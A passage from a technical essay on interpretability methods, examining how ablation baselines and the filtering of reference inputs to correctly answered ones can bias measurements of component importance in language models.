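Li and Janson offer a way to separate the two causes. They call an ablation "total" if the replacement value is independent of the test input, as with zero, a fixed mean or a randomly drawn donor. Every total ablation deletes everything the component conveyed about the test input, so if one damages the model more than another, the extra damage must come from the replacement value.

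The least damaging constant therefore gives the best estimate of what removal costs. In optimal ablation, that constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $M(x)$ is the full model's output, $M(x; a)$ is its output with the component set to $a$, and $L$ measures the distance between them. Li and Janson use the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. No random replacement can do better on average. Because it is independent of the test input, its expected loss is an average of the losses of the constants it might take, and each of those is at least as large as the loss at $a^*$.

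They illustrate the difference with a model that has only two possible inputs, each with its own label, and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without the component's information, a sensible output is 50% for each label, which gives a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the component is instead given the value it has on the other input, the model is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

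In practice the constant has to be learned, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. On IOI in GPT-2 small, they compared the methods for all 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. By their argument, about two-thirds of the typical mean-ablation loss was added harm.

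Failed inputs can explain little of that. The means came from 20,000 IOI prompts, and the model would fail on only about 1% of them at the rate Zhang's group measured. Using prompts with three different names instead made little difference, with a ratio of 31.7%. Inserting a mean can do harm even when all the computations averaged were successful, so a large loss under an unfiltered mean doesn't by itself show that errors contaminated the mean.

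A researcher could isolate the part due to failures by comparing the optimal constant, the correct-only mean and the unfiltered mean on the same test inputs. Head A shows why the choice of test inputs matters in this comparison. In this example, $q = 0.4$ and the loss is the squared change in the margin. Li and Janson note that when the loss is squared and the downstream computation is linear, the best constant is the mean over the test inputs.

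| Test inputs | Loss with the best constant | Loss with the unfiltered mean | Loss with the correct-only mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 0 | 1.44 | 0 |
| Successes and failures, 60:40 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 3.60 |

Which mean adds less harm depends on the inputs used for evaluation. On successes alone, the unfiltered mean adds 1.44 of harm and the correct-only mean adds none. On the full mix, the unfiltered mean is the best constant, and the correct-only mean adds 1.44 of harm because it makes head A push towards the right answer on inputs the model got wrong.

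The top row also shows a limit of the argument, which measures only lost information. Head A adds 2 logits to every success, but removing it loses no information, because its output is the same on every success and doesn't indicate which one the model is processing. A component can therefore be useful without providing information. Li and Janson acknowledge that they have no entirely precise definition of importance.

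Li and Janson's loss compares the ablated model with the full model's own output, not with the correct answer, so repairing a mistake counts as damage. If the correct-only mean raises head A's contribution on a failed input from −1 to +2, the margin improves by 3 but the squared loss is 9. Measured against the correct answer, the same change would be an improvement. Li and Janson prefer the model's own output partly because no ablation can then score better than the intact model. Ablation can raise the margin above the intact model's, so a constant chosen to maximise the margin could simply favour the right answers and wouldn't measure the harm caused by removal.

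The argument also requires the replacement to be independent of the test input. Separate means for each template don't strictly meet that condition, because the test input's template determines which mean is used. Comparing two means for the same template avoids the problem.

Even the optimal constant can do some harm. If a component always conveys strong and exact information, it may have no neutral value. The constant also depends on the inputs used to fit it. Zhang and colleagues fitted theirs on the same prompts they used to find circuits. These included prompts the model got wrong, 135 of 13,000 for IOI and 1,027 of 3,000 for Docstring. They trained the constants to match the full model's output, so on about a third of the Docstring prompts the target distribution gave a wrong answer the highest probability.

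## How failed inputs change resampled replacements

Because resample ablation uses one donor per run, each run receives a value from either a correct input or a failed one, never a blend of the two, and a researcher can sort the runs by donor afterwards. Let $E_{\text{ok}}(x)$ be the average effect on test input $x$ over the correct donors, and $E_{\text{fail}}(x)$ the average over the failed ones. Then

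$$E_{\text{res}}(x) = (1-q)\,E_{\text{ok}}(x) + q\,E_{\text{fail}}(x).$$

This only splits an average into two groups, so it is exact even when the model is nonlinear. Including the failed donors changes the result by $q\,(E_{\text{fail}} - E_{\text{ok}})$ compared with a correct-only reference.

One set of runs therefore gives the average effect for many reference sets. If the effect averages −0.2 with correct donors and −1.0 with failed ones, an unfiltered reference would give −0.21 at the IOI failure rate, −0.48 at the Docstring rate and −0.52 at Gemma's ARC-Challenge rate. A reference with equal numbers of correct and failed donors would give −0.6. If a paper reports the two averages separately, readers can calculate the result for any mix.

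A researcher can split donors the same way by any label, such as template, answer letter or margin. Splitting by margin would help to separate wrong answers from those with a small margin. A researcher could still split ABC prompts by template, but not by failure, because they have no correct answer.

The formula applies to anything averaged over runs, including the margin, the loss and the share of runs that end in a wrong answer. It doesn't apply directly to a faithfulness score, which divides one average by another, so the averages have to be reweighted before the division. If the choice of donor depends on the test input, $q$ has to be the failure rate among the donors available to that input. For example, when each prompt gets a donor from its own template, $q$ may differ between templates.

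### Head A with a nonlinear step

Mean ablation can be split in this way only if everything downstream is linear. The split fails otherwise, as it can for head A from the earlier example, which outputs +2 on every success and −1 on every failure. Suppose a later layer passes on the output $a$ only when it is positive, so the contribution to the margin is $\max(0, a)$.

At $q = 0.4$ the head's mean output is 0.8. Mean ablation on a success lowers the head's contribution from 2 to 0.8, a fall of 1.2. Under resampling, 60% of the donors leave the contribution at 2 and 40% reduce it to 0. The average contribution is 1.2, so the average fall is 0.8.

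| Method | Fall with correct-only reference | Fall with failed-only reference | 60:40 average of the two | Actual fall with unfiltered reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Resample ablation | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A researcher who knew only the two mean-ablation results would predict the wrong value for the unfiltered mean. They can get the correct value only by running the model again with the blended vector.

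Mean ablation doesn't always give the larger fall. If the later layer capped the contribution at 1 instead of cutting it off at 0, the fall would be 0.2 under mean ablation and 0.8 under resampling. So a gap between the two methods, like the one Miller and colleagues measured on IOI, isn't in itself a sign of failed donors.

The average can also hide wrong answers in individual runs. Suppose the intact margin is 1.5 in the earlier example of the layer that cuts off negative values. Mean ablation leaves a margin of 0.3 and resampling leaves an average margin of 0.7, both of which are positive and so correspond to a right answer. But every failed donor lowers the margin to −0.5, so 40% of the resampled runs end in the wrong answer.

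Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a related argument against means in the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, its 2022 series of posts on testing explanations of neural networks. It imagines a model that predicts a number and has a module that is irrelevant, except that setting it to its mean raises the prediction. Mean ablation then makes the module look useful on test inputs where the model already guesses too high, and harmful where it guesses too low. The module's apparent effect therefore depends on which kind of mistake the model tends to make. Random donors avoid this problem because each supplies a value that the module actually produces.

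### Shared and separate donors

To test a circuit, researchers replace everything outside it at once, so they have to decide whether all the replaced components take their values from the same donor.

If they do, each run has either a correct donor or a failed one, and the formula above still holds with the same $q$. A failed donor then supplies a coherent but wrong computation. In many of the traced IOI errors, for example, earlier heads directed the Name Movers to the wrong name. If a researcher replaces the activations of both groups of heads with those from a sentence where this happened, the run receives both the misdirection and the wrong name that the Name Movers copied.

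When each component has its own donor, most runs mix correct and failed donors. For $n$ components, the chance that every donor is correct is $(1-q)^n$. At $q = 0.1$ and $n = 20$, that is about 12%, and a run contains two failed donors on average. The table applies the same calculation to the attention heads outside the published IOI and Docstring circuits, assuming donors are ordinary task prompts.

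| Case | Failure rate | Components replaced | Runs with no failed donor, shared | Runs with no failed donor, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10% | 20 | 90% | 12% |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.9% | 118 | 99% | 35% |
| Docstring, four-layer model | 35% | 24 | 65% | 0.003% |

Even on IOI, where failures are rare, about two-thirds of the runs with separate donors would contain at least one value from a failed input.

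Whether this matters depends on how the faulty values combine. Suppose each of the 20 components in the invented example lowers the margin by 0.1 logits when its donor is a failed input, the effects add up, and the test input has a margin of 1. Both designs lower the margin by 0.2 on average. With a shared donor, 10% of runs lose 2 logits and give the wrong answer. With separate donors, a wrong answer requires at least 11 failed donors out of 20, which happens in less than one in a million runs. But if one faulty value were enough to make the answer wrong, 10% of runs would give a wrong answer with a shared donor and 88% with separate donors.

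Separate donors can introduce errors even when the reference includes only inputs the model gets right. On such an input, one component may make an error that another component cancels. A shared donor supplies both the error and the correction, while separate donors can insert the error without the correction.

The method in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* requires researchers to decide which components share a donor. They start with an explanation of which parts of the network matter and what each one computes. Working back from the output, the method replaces activations with values from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. Suppose a component is meant to check only whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. If the test input starts with 5, the method can use the component's value from an input that starts with 8. For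 parts that are supposed to be irrelevant, it can use values from any input in the dataset. If the explanation is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

When several supposedly irrelevant parts feed into the same component, the algorithm takes all their replacement activations from one donor input. With separate donors, the result would depend on how the researcher divided the network into units, since an attention layer can count as one unit or as one unit per head.

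The appendix discusses a case with four irrelevant activations, two feeding into one component and two into another. The authors think one, two or four donors would be reasonable, but each choice tests a slightly different claim. They default to two rather than four partly so that the inserted values keep some of their usual correlations, though they aren't sure which correlations matter.

A single run can still combine many inputs. Redwood's most detailed explanation of a small model that checks whether parentheses are balanced used up to 51 inputs at once. That model had an average loss of 0.0003, so failed donors must have been very rare. If donors failed at the IOI rate instead, 51 independent donors would include at least one failure 36% of the time.

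Redwood Research lists separate sampling among the ways a false explanation can pass the test. If two terms tend to rise and fall together, drawing them from different inputs makes their sum vary less. If that variation was harming the model, the scrubbed model will seem to do better than it should. In the example of the 20 components that each subtract 0.1 logits, separate donors almost eliminate the wrong answers, but only because they break up errors that normally occur together.

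### Small donor pools

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used an early form of resampling from a small pool in *The Hydra Effect*. They studied a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with values from 15 other prompts in the dataset. Their main finding, which gives the paper its title, was that later layers often make up for much of what the ablation removes.

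Averaged over donors, ablation reduced the layer's direct contribution to the model's preferred token to about zero. But the result varied substantially between donors, and McGrath and colleagues concluded that resampling needs a reasonably large sample. They say the model can complete the prompts correctly, so most of this variation probably did not come from failed donors. A donor can differ from the test input in many other ways. For example, a donor whose answer is "baseball" would still support the right answer to the Wagner prompt.

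Failed donors add to this variation because a small pool may contain too many or too few of them. A random pool of 15 ordinary IOI sentences has a 12% chance of containing at least one failure. A single failure makes up 6.7% of the pool, more than seven times the true rate. If failed donors lower the margin by 3 logits more than correct ones, that one sentence changes the average effect by 0.2 logits, compared with 0.03 for all the failures in a very large pool. On Docstring, a pool of 15 would contain between three and eight failures, or 20% to 53% of the pool, about 90% of the time.

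In the nonlinear version of head A, each donor lowers the margin by either 0 or 2, and the true average at $q = 0.4$ is 0.8. With 15 random donors, the estimate has a standard error of 0.25. Reducing that to 0.05 would take 384 donors. This noise comes entirely from how many failed donors happen to be in the pool, so a researcher who knew $q$ could run one correct donor and one failed donor, weight the results 60:40, and get the exact answer.

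Donors within each group normally differ too, so two runs wouldn't be enough in a real model. But sampling the groups separately and weighting them by $q$ still removes the noise from an uneven mix. It also lets researchers study rare failures. To collect 50 failed IOI donors, a researcher would have to run GPT-2 small on about 5,700 ordinary sentences, which takes little compute because those runs need no ablation.

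If every test input uses the same pool of 15 donors and that pool contains too many failures, all the measured effects are biased in the same way, and adding more test inputs doesn't reduce the bias. With fresh donors for each test input, the imbalances tend to cancel. This is why Zhang and colleagues could use one donor per prompt and still get stable averages over the 10,884 IOI prompts on which they scored circuits. The result for any single prompt still depends on which donor it got.

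### Expected loss and errors that move between inputs

Redwood Research scores an explanation by the model's average loss after all the swaps, scaled so that the intact model's loss is 100% and the loss with randomly shuffled labels is 0%. The score doesn't compare the model's answers to individual inputs before and after the swaps.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* defends this choice by arguing that part of what a model does on a given input may be random noise that nothing about the task explains. An explanation that had to match every output would have to account for this noise too. In the extreme case, researchers would have to explain the outputs of a network with random, untrained weights, which isn't doing anything interesting.

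The authors apply this to a tiny model that stores two variables in one neuron, where interference between the variables causes errors on some inputs. Scrubbing replaces the interference on each input with interference from another, randomly chosen input. The errors no longer fall on the same inputs, but the average loss stays roughly the same. The authors consider this a success because the explanation treats the interference as random, and the result is consistent with that. They add that this works only if the errors are unstructured. If the model were compensating for them, the explanation would have to include that.

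Resampling can move failures between inputs in the same way. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time on an invented task with two possible answers. Every failure comes from a faulty value in one component, and that value would make any input fail. With donors drawn at random, the runs divide as follows.

| Test input | Correct donor | Failed donor |
|---|---|---|
| Model was right | 81% of runs, still right | 9% of runs, now wrong |
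| Model was wrong | 9% of runs, now right | 1% of runs, still wrong |

The failure rate is 10% before and after ablation. If all wrong answers have the same loss, and all right answers share another, the expected loss is also unchanged. Yet the ablated model repeats only a tenth of the original model's errors.

A reader of the appendix raised this problem in the comments. Suppose a model has learned to output $\sin(x)$, and researchers test it on data where the right answer is always 0. If the swaps changed its output to $\cos(x)$, the average squared error would stay the same and the explanation would score 100%, even though the output had changed for almost every $x$. The reader suggested comparing the new output with the original one on each input.

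One of the authors replied that the measure should depend on the question. To explain why the model outputs $\sin(x)$, researchers should measure the distance from $\sin(x)$. If they want to explain why the model does this badly on the data, $\cos(x)$ is an acceptable substitute because it does equally badly. The reader answered that researchers who study an unfamiliar model don't know that it computes $\sin(x)$ but can still compare its outputs, and asked why they shouldn't require both a similar loss and similar outputs.

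The author answered that similar outputs wouldn't guarantee a complete explanation. If a model computes $\sin(x) + \sin(x) - \sin(x)$, an explanation with a single $\sin(x)$ matches every output but misses two components that cancel out. The author conceded that comparing outputs would rule out more false explanations. The main drawback would be having to explain noise that researchers may not care about.

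This defence is good when the question is why a model scores as well as it does, but much less convincing when the question is how failed donors affect a measurement, because the researcher then needs to know which inputs gained errors and which lost them. The argument about noise is also weaker for errors with identifiable causes, such as the IOI mistakes that Zhang and colleagues traced to particular object words.

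A model's errors also make it easier for false explanations to pass. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on small programs whose workings they knew. One program sums a list of numbers but always gives a total 2 too high. The last number in the list is always 1 or −1, and the false explanation claims that the program ignores it. Swapping in the last number from another list reduces the error to 0 a quarter of the time, raises it to 4 a quarter of the time and leaves it at 2 otherwise. The average error is still 2, so the false explanation gets a perfect score.

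Scheurer and colleagues found that this happens mainly when the model performs imperfectly. If a model makes no errors, swaps can't improve its answers on some inputs to offset the damage on others. They recommend checking the loss on individual inputs, and report that researchers at Redwood had begun to do so. Switching to another method may not solve the problem. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) examined three ways of testing explanations and found that each accepts some explanations that at least one of the others rejects.

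Expected performance can even improve if the choice of donor depends on the right answer to the test input. The appendix describes a game in which a model is asked for the last binary digit of a scrambled number. In easy mode, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model can't unscramble numbers, so it guesses in easy mode and answers "I don't know" in hard mode, which earns 0 points. It averages 0.25 points per round if the two modes are equally common.

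Suppose someone falsely claims that the model computes the right answer in hard mode. Causal scrubbing then replaces each hard input with an input that should produce the same answer if the claim is true. Half of these replacements are easy inputs on which the model outputs the digit that is right for the hard input. The scrubbed model therefore scores 10 points on half the hard rounds, which raises its overall average to about 2.6, ten times the original model's average. Donors drawn independently of the test input can't bring in its answer this way, even if the model gets every donor right.

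With independent donors, a researcher can report the average effect and also break it down by whether the model got the test input and the donor right. This gives four effects, one for each cell of the table above. Weighted by how often each combination occurs, they add up to the overall average effect. The separate effects show whether failed donors are changing the model's right answers to wrong ones and whether correct donors are fixing answers it had wrong.

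## Using only reference inputs the model answers correctly

The simplest way to keep failed computation out of the replacement values is to drop every reference input the model got wrong, which sets $q$ to zero in the mixture formula. The argument for this is that researchers want to explain how the model succeeds at a task, and the mechanism behind its successes may not have worked when it failed. Activations from failed runs therefore can't serve as a baseline for that mechanism.

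### The three steps

The first step is to choose an aim. Mueller and colleagues found two aims in earlier work on circuits, often mixed in the same paper. Some researchers want to find the components that improve performance on the task. Others want to find every component with a strong effect, including those that make performance worse. The benchmark scores the two aims separately, using a curve of how faithful a method's circuits are at each size. The score for the first aim is the area under the curve, which is large when the circuits do the task well. The score for the second is the area between the curve and 100%, which is small when the circuits behave like the full model. A correct-only reference suits the first aim. Mueller and colleagues think the second aim is more useful for explaining the model's full algorithm, including unwanted behaviour.

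Zhang and colleagues consider the first aim incomplete. They argue that a circuit meant to explain a model's behaviour should also account for the model's mistakes, because a circuit that answers correctly where the model answered incorrectly can't show why the model went wrong.

The second step is an empirical claim, and it is true of only some failures. GPT-2 XL may have no sound mechanism for addition, but on the parentheses task it had heads that favoured the right token on prompts it got wrong. Something similar happens in written reasoning. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro arithmetic problems along with a wrong value and told it to treat that value as definitive. It answered with the wrong value on all 12 problems. In a case they call representative, the model worked out the right number,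 then replaced it in the final answer. A filter on final answers would discard that run, although nearly all of its computation was sound.

The third step, from "the mechanism didn't work here" to "this is no baseline", depends on what the replacement is for. Liang and Pan (2026) used replacements to repair broken runs in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* They trained a three-layer transformer to do arithmetic in a series of internal "thought" vectors instead of written steps. In the shortest version of the task that has an intermediate result, the model gets three numbers. It has to multiply the first two and add 1, then multiply the result by the third and add 1, taking the remainder after division by 50 each time. For 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 13 and the answer is 16.

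Liang and Pan then doubled one of the inputs. With 3, 8 and 5, the intermediate result is 25 and the answer is 26. They copied activations from the original run into the altered run, one place at a time, and checked whether the answer went back to 16. When they had altered the second number, copying the activation after the second layer at the position just before the first thought vector restored the original answer every time. They used only examples the model had solved in the original run. This filter is clearly right for their purpose, because if the model had computed 14 instead of 13 in the original run, copying its activation couldn't have restored the right answer, and the place would have looked irrelevant even if it held the intermediate result.

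Ablation, by contrast, uses replacements to remove the mechanism's contribution, so the mechanism doesn't need to work on the reference inputs. The ABC prompts for IOI are useful because they contain no repeated name for the mechanism to detect. The argument for correct-only references is therefore strong for inserting a working computation but much weaker for removing one. The remaining concern for ablation is spoofing, since activations from an input the model gets wrong may add a harmful signal that the component would not produce on an input the model gets right.

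### What researchers filter in practice

Filtering is common, but studies apply it to different sets of inputs. One part of Mueller's benchmark tests claims about what an activation represents. Suppose the claim is that certain features of a model's activations store whether to carry a one in addition. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry and 30 + 47 doesn't. If the claim is right, copying those features from the model's run on the second sum into its run on the first should make it answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps in which the model gives the predicted answer.

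In this part of the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues drop every example on which the model gets the original input or any of its counterfactuals wrong, so they filter both test inputs and donors. Without this filter, if the model in the example had mistakenly carried a one in 30 + 47, the swap would leave the answer at 42 and count against a true claim. They suggest that later versions could also try to explain failures.

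Requiring the model to answer both the original and the counterfactual input correctly can discard a lot of data. Gemma-2 2B gets 65% of the benchmark's additions right under free generation. If it did equally well on the counterfactual sums and its errors were independent, only 42% of the pairs would remain. The filter also requires every donor input to have a right answer. For IOI, this part of the benchmark uses sentences with the names' roles changed, which still have right answers. The part that tests circuits uses ABC prompts, which don't, so researchers couldn't apply the same filter there.

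Other studies filter only the original inputs or only the reference inputs, or don't make clear which they filter. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B sequences of random tokens that followed an ABA or ABB pattern. After two complete examples, the model had to finish a third, and it was right 95% of the time. To find the heads responsible, they copied activations between pairs of prompts in which the same token played different roles. They used 20 prompts that the model had answered correctly, but didn't specify whether it also had to answer the other prompt in each pair correctly. If it didn't have to, it would get about one in 20 of the prompts they copied activations from wrong.

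They then ran 20 further prompts with the heads they had found ablated. They don't report whether they kept only prompts the model answered correctly, or what value they used to replace the heads' outputs. At a 5% failure rate, a set of 20 unfiltered prompts has a 64% chance of containing at least one that the model gets wrong.

| Experiment | Filter on test inputs | Filter on inputs that supply activations |
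|---|---|---|
| Liang and Pan, repairing altered runs | Altered versions of inputs the model got right | Correct only |
| Liang and Pan, blocking attention | Correct only | No donors |
| Mueller and colleagues, what activations represent | Correct only | Correct only |
| Yang and colleagues, copying between prompts | Correct only | Unclear |
| Yang and colleagues, ablation | None reported | Replacement value not reported |

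Researchers can also set a standard for the whole model instead of for each input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied five models on the task of copying a token from earlier in a random sequence. Four were right at least 92.9% of the time, but the smallest was right only 30% to 67% of the time, depending on how common the tokens were. The study kept that model as a boundary case and qualified its results.

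It matters a good deal whether a researcher filters the reference inputs, the inputs being ablated, or both. In the invented task from the previous section, the model fails 10% of the time because of faulty values in one component, and any input that receives a faulty value fails. Resampling that component gives a different result for each combination of filters.

| Test inputs | Donors | Accuracy before ablation | Accuracy after ablation | Change |
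|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Correct only | All | 100% | 90% | −10 points |
| All | Correct only | 90% | 100% | +10 points |
| Correct only | Correct only | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The component seems to help the model when we filter only the test inputs and to harm it when we filter only the donors. When we filter both, it seems to have no effect, even though it causes every error the model makes.

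When the model answers every test input correctly, accuracy starts at 100% and can only fall, so even a harmless disturbance may look like damage. Liang and Pan's attention experiment shows how to check for this. On examples the model had solved, they stopped the answer position from reading any of the thought vectors or the two markers around them, and accuracy dropped from 100% to 3.8%. When they then made one of these positions readable at a time, accuracy was 97% with only the second thought vector readable. Blocking the other positions clearly did little harm as long as the answer position could still read the intermediate result.

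### Selecting on the outcome

A more basic objection is that filtering by correctness selects activations partly by their effect. The component's activation helps determine the model's answer, and the answer determines whether the input stays in the reference set.

In an invented example, a component randomly adds either 1 or −1 logits to the margin, whatever the input. The rest of the model adds 2 on half the inputs and 0 on the other half. The margin is then 3, 1, 1 or −1, each equally often, so the model is right three times out of four. The component's average contribution is zero over all inputs, but $(1 - 1 + 1)/3 = 1/3$ over the inputs the model gets right. Keeping only those inputs makes the noise look slightly helpful, because it removes only cases in which the component lowered the margin. Replacing the component's output with this correct-only mean on all test inputs raises the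 average margin by a third of a logit, which makes the component look harmful.

Pan and Pan give a general formula for the size of this shift. Let $C$ be 1 if the model answers an input correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $A$ be any quantity measured on the same input. The gap $\Delta$ is the average of $A$ over the correct inputs minus its average over all inputs. Because $C$ is either 0 or 1, its average is the probability of a correct answer, $P(C=1)$, and the average of $A$ over the correct inputs is $E[AC]$ divided by that probability. By the definition of covariance, $E[AC]$ equals $\mathrm{Cov}(A, C)$ plus $P(C=1)$ times $E[A]$. Dividing by $P(C=1)$ shows that the average over the correct inputs exceeds $E[A]$ by

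$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C=1)}.$$

The proof does not depend on how the model works. In the noise example, $E[AC]$ is 1/4, $E[A]$ is 0 and $P(C=1)$ is 3/4, so the gap is again 1/3.

Pan and Pan studied how chain-of-thought reasoning is evaluated, rather than ablation. Chain-of-thought reasoning is the written steps a model produces before its answer. Researchers want to know whether the answer depends on those steps, and some check this only on questions the model got right. Pan and Pan wrote arithmetic problems in which later steps depend on earlier ones. For each problem, they made a second version with one intermediate value changed and computed the new right answer. In their study, $C$ records whether the model solved the original problem, and $A$ records whether it gave the right answer to the changed one.

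| GLM-5.3 on 1,000 problems | Right on changed version | Wrong on changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Right on original | 299 | 216 |
| Wrong on original | 208 | 277 |

GLM-5.3 solved the changed version of 507 out of 1,000 problems, or 50.7%. Among the 515 problems whose original version it solved, it also solved the changed version of 299, or 58.1%, a gap of 7.4 percentage points. The formula gives the same result, since the covariance is $0.299 - 0.507 \times 0.515 = 0.038$, and dividing by 0.515 gives 0.074. Three other models that made errors had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, although the first two were too uncertain to rule out zero.

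The formula applies to ablation, but the 7.4-point figure does not, because it measures how often a model correctly answers an edited problem, not how far a filter would move a component's mean activation. If $A$ is one coordinate of a component's activation, the gap is the difference between the correct-only mean and the unfiltered mean in that coordinate. This is the mixture formula in another form, so filtering leaves the mean unchanged only if the activation is uncorrelated with success. In resample ablation, $A$ can be the margin on the test input after the donor's activation is inserted, and the gap is then exactly the amount by which a correct-only reference changes the average effect. In mean ablation, the formula gives only the shift in the inserted vector, not the resulting change in the margin.

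The best reply to the objection is that a donor's success and the ablation's result come from different runs. The researcher chooses donors that the model answered correctly, then inserts their activations into other inputs and measures the effect there. Each measurement is sound, because the model does behave that way when it receives that value. But it would be a mistake to treat the correct-only mean as the component's usual output. In the noise example, inserting 1/3 in place of a value that averages zero does have an effect of a third of a logit, but that doesn't show that the component normally does harm.

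### Easy inputs

Success and activation can be correlated for several reasons, most obviously difficulty. A model succeeds more often on easy inputs, so a correct-only reference overrepresents them. Pan and Pan counted the steps they could have edited in each problem. GLM-5.3 solved 75% of the problems with one such step but only 30% of those with eleven. The share of problems with one such step rose from 11.5% of the full set to 16.7% of the solved problems, while the share with eleven fell from 10.3% to 6.0%.

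If a component is active mainly on long problems, and the model often gets those wrong, the component's mean over correctly answered inputs will understate its usual activity, even if no activation in the set is faulty. Correctly answered inputs also differ among themselves. Zhang and colleagues tested a circuit for Llama-3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge that kept 2% of the model's connections. It gave the same answer as the full model on 80.0% of the questions the model got right, but on only 46.7% of those whose margins matched the margins of the model's errors. Narrowly correct answers may therefore depend on parts of the network that matter less for easy ones, and keeping only correct answers doesn't ensure that both kinds appear in their usual proportions.

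A defender of correct-only references can answer that researchers can correct for difficulty. They can draw successes so that each level of difficulty has the same share as in the full set, or weight them to the same effect. Pan and Pan show how much this could achieve by splitting the covariance. If $D$ is the level of difficulty, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A, C) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(E[A \mid D],\, E[C \mid D]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(A, C \mid D)\big].$$

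The first term comes from differences between difficulty levels, and the second from inputs at the same level. When difficulty was measured by the number of editable steps, the first term accounted for 3.1 of the 7.4 points for GLM-5.3, and the second for 4.2. When Pan and Pan weighted the solved problems to correct for the number of steps, the gap shrank by 23% or 34%, depending on how they estimated the weights.

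Most of the gap therefore remained, and nobody knows what caused it. The number of steps was also an imperfect measure, since GLM-5.3 was right on the changed version of 32% of the problems with seven editable steps but 55% of those with eleven. A researcher could split the shift in a component's mean in the same way, by balancing template, answer letter or length and measuring how much of the shift disappears.

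Weighting also fails when a model gets every prompt at some level wrong. The GPT-2 models in the study by Rai and colleagues got none of the four-parenthesis prompts right, so a correct-only reference for those models would contain no such prompts to weight. Effects measured with that reference would describe components relative to a narrower task than the one the researcher set out to study.

### Components that become linked

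Filtering can also make independent components statistically dependent. Suppose a model has two routes to the answer. Each works on half the inputs, independently of the other, and the model is right if at least one works.

| Route 1 | Route 2 | Answer | Share of all inputs | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Right | 25% | 33% |
| Works | Fails | Right | 25% | 33% |
| Fails | Works | Right | 25% | 33% |
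| Fails | Fails | Wrong | 25% | 0% |

Across all inputs, whether route 1 worked is independent of whether route 2 did. Among the successes, route 2 worked on every input where route 1 failed, but on only half of those where route 1 worked. Someone who looked only at successes might conclude that route 2 is a backup that turns on when route 1 fails. This is Berkson's paradox, which can arise whenever two independent causes affect the same result and an analyst selects cases by that result.

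The link matters when a researcher replaces both routes at once. Suppose that a value from a working route would also work on the test input, and a value from a failed route would not. With unfiltered donors, both routes fail in 25% of runs, whether they share a donor or have separate ones. With correct-only donors, a shared donor never gives a wrong answer, because at least one route worked in every donor. With separate correct-only donors, each route has a one-in-three chance of receiving a failed value, so both fail in 11% of runs. The filter makes the two designs give different results because separate donors can supply two failed values, a combination that no single donor in the filtered set contains.

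Redundant routes are common in real models. Wang et al. and McGrath et al. both found parts of a network that compensate for what an ablation removes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also cites Dutta et al. (2024), who found several parallel paths in Llama-2 7B that each wrote the answer using a different part of the prompt. But these findings show only that a model can have more than one route. For Berkson's paradox to matter, the routes must also fail on different inputs, which those studies did not set out to measure.

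Pan and Pan consider the same structure in written reasoning. A model might reach a right answer through its written steps or through a shortcut, such as a hint in the prompt. Selecting right answers would then link the two. They constructed a case in which this selection reverses which of two simulated models relies more on its written steps. The first relies on them 45% of the time and the second 70%, but among correct answers the figures become 50% and 31%. The example needs extreme assumptions. The second model is right only about 2.5% of the time, and reasoning without a shortcut succeeds once in a thousand attempts. When Pan and Pan raised that success rate to one in ten, only 3 of the 39,999 combinations they tried still reversed the order.

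The experiments don't show that the link occurs in practice. The test detected no use of shortcuts in the main runs, but it could have missed some because it couldn't detect a model silently using a correct hint, and 72% of the hints were correct. However, the measured gaps, between 1.6 and 7.4 points, were also smaller than the 12 to 56 points that a simplified version of the two-route theory predicted.

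In ablation, a researcher can avoid this problem by replacing one component at a time, which never combines values from different donors. Each route's average still changes, because the route works on two-thirds of the successes but only half of all inputs. This is the ordinary shift given by the covariance formula. When replacing many components, the researcher can use a shared donor to preserve the combinations found in the successes. The researcher can test whether one route is a backup for the other by disabling the first and checking whether the second changes, which it wouldn't in the invented model.

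### A baseline is a choice

A more general reply is that an ablation always measures a component against some reference, and no reference is the natural one. Mueller and colleagues say that the counterfactual input largely defines the task under study. On this view, a researcher who uses only successes measures how the test input's activation compares with those the component produces when the model is right. That is a different quantity from the effect under an unfiltered reference, rather than a biased estimate of it.

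Pan and Pan take a similar view in their own field. They treat a score computed on correct answers as a legitimate measure of a narrower population, and ask researchers to report which population they used. They also recommend using every case when the quantity can be measured on all of them. This is usually possible in ablation because the model also produces activations on inputs it gets wrong, so a researcher can compute both means and report both effects.

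The reply holds as long as the stated conclusion matches the reference. For head A from the earlier example, an effect of zero correctly shows that its output on this input doesn't differ from its output on other successes. But the argument for correct-only references was about whether the head helps the model succeed, and zero is the wrong answer to that question.

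## Reference sets that keep the failed inputs

A researcher who keeps the failed inputs has to decide what share of the reference set they should make up. That share can match the model's failure rate on the task, be set to a fixed value, or be 100%.

### The unfiltered reference

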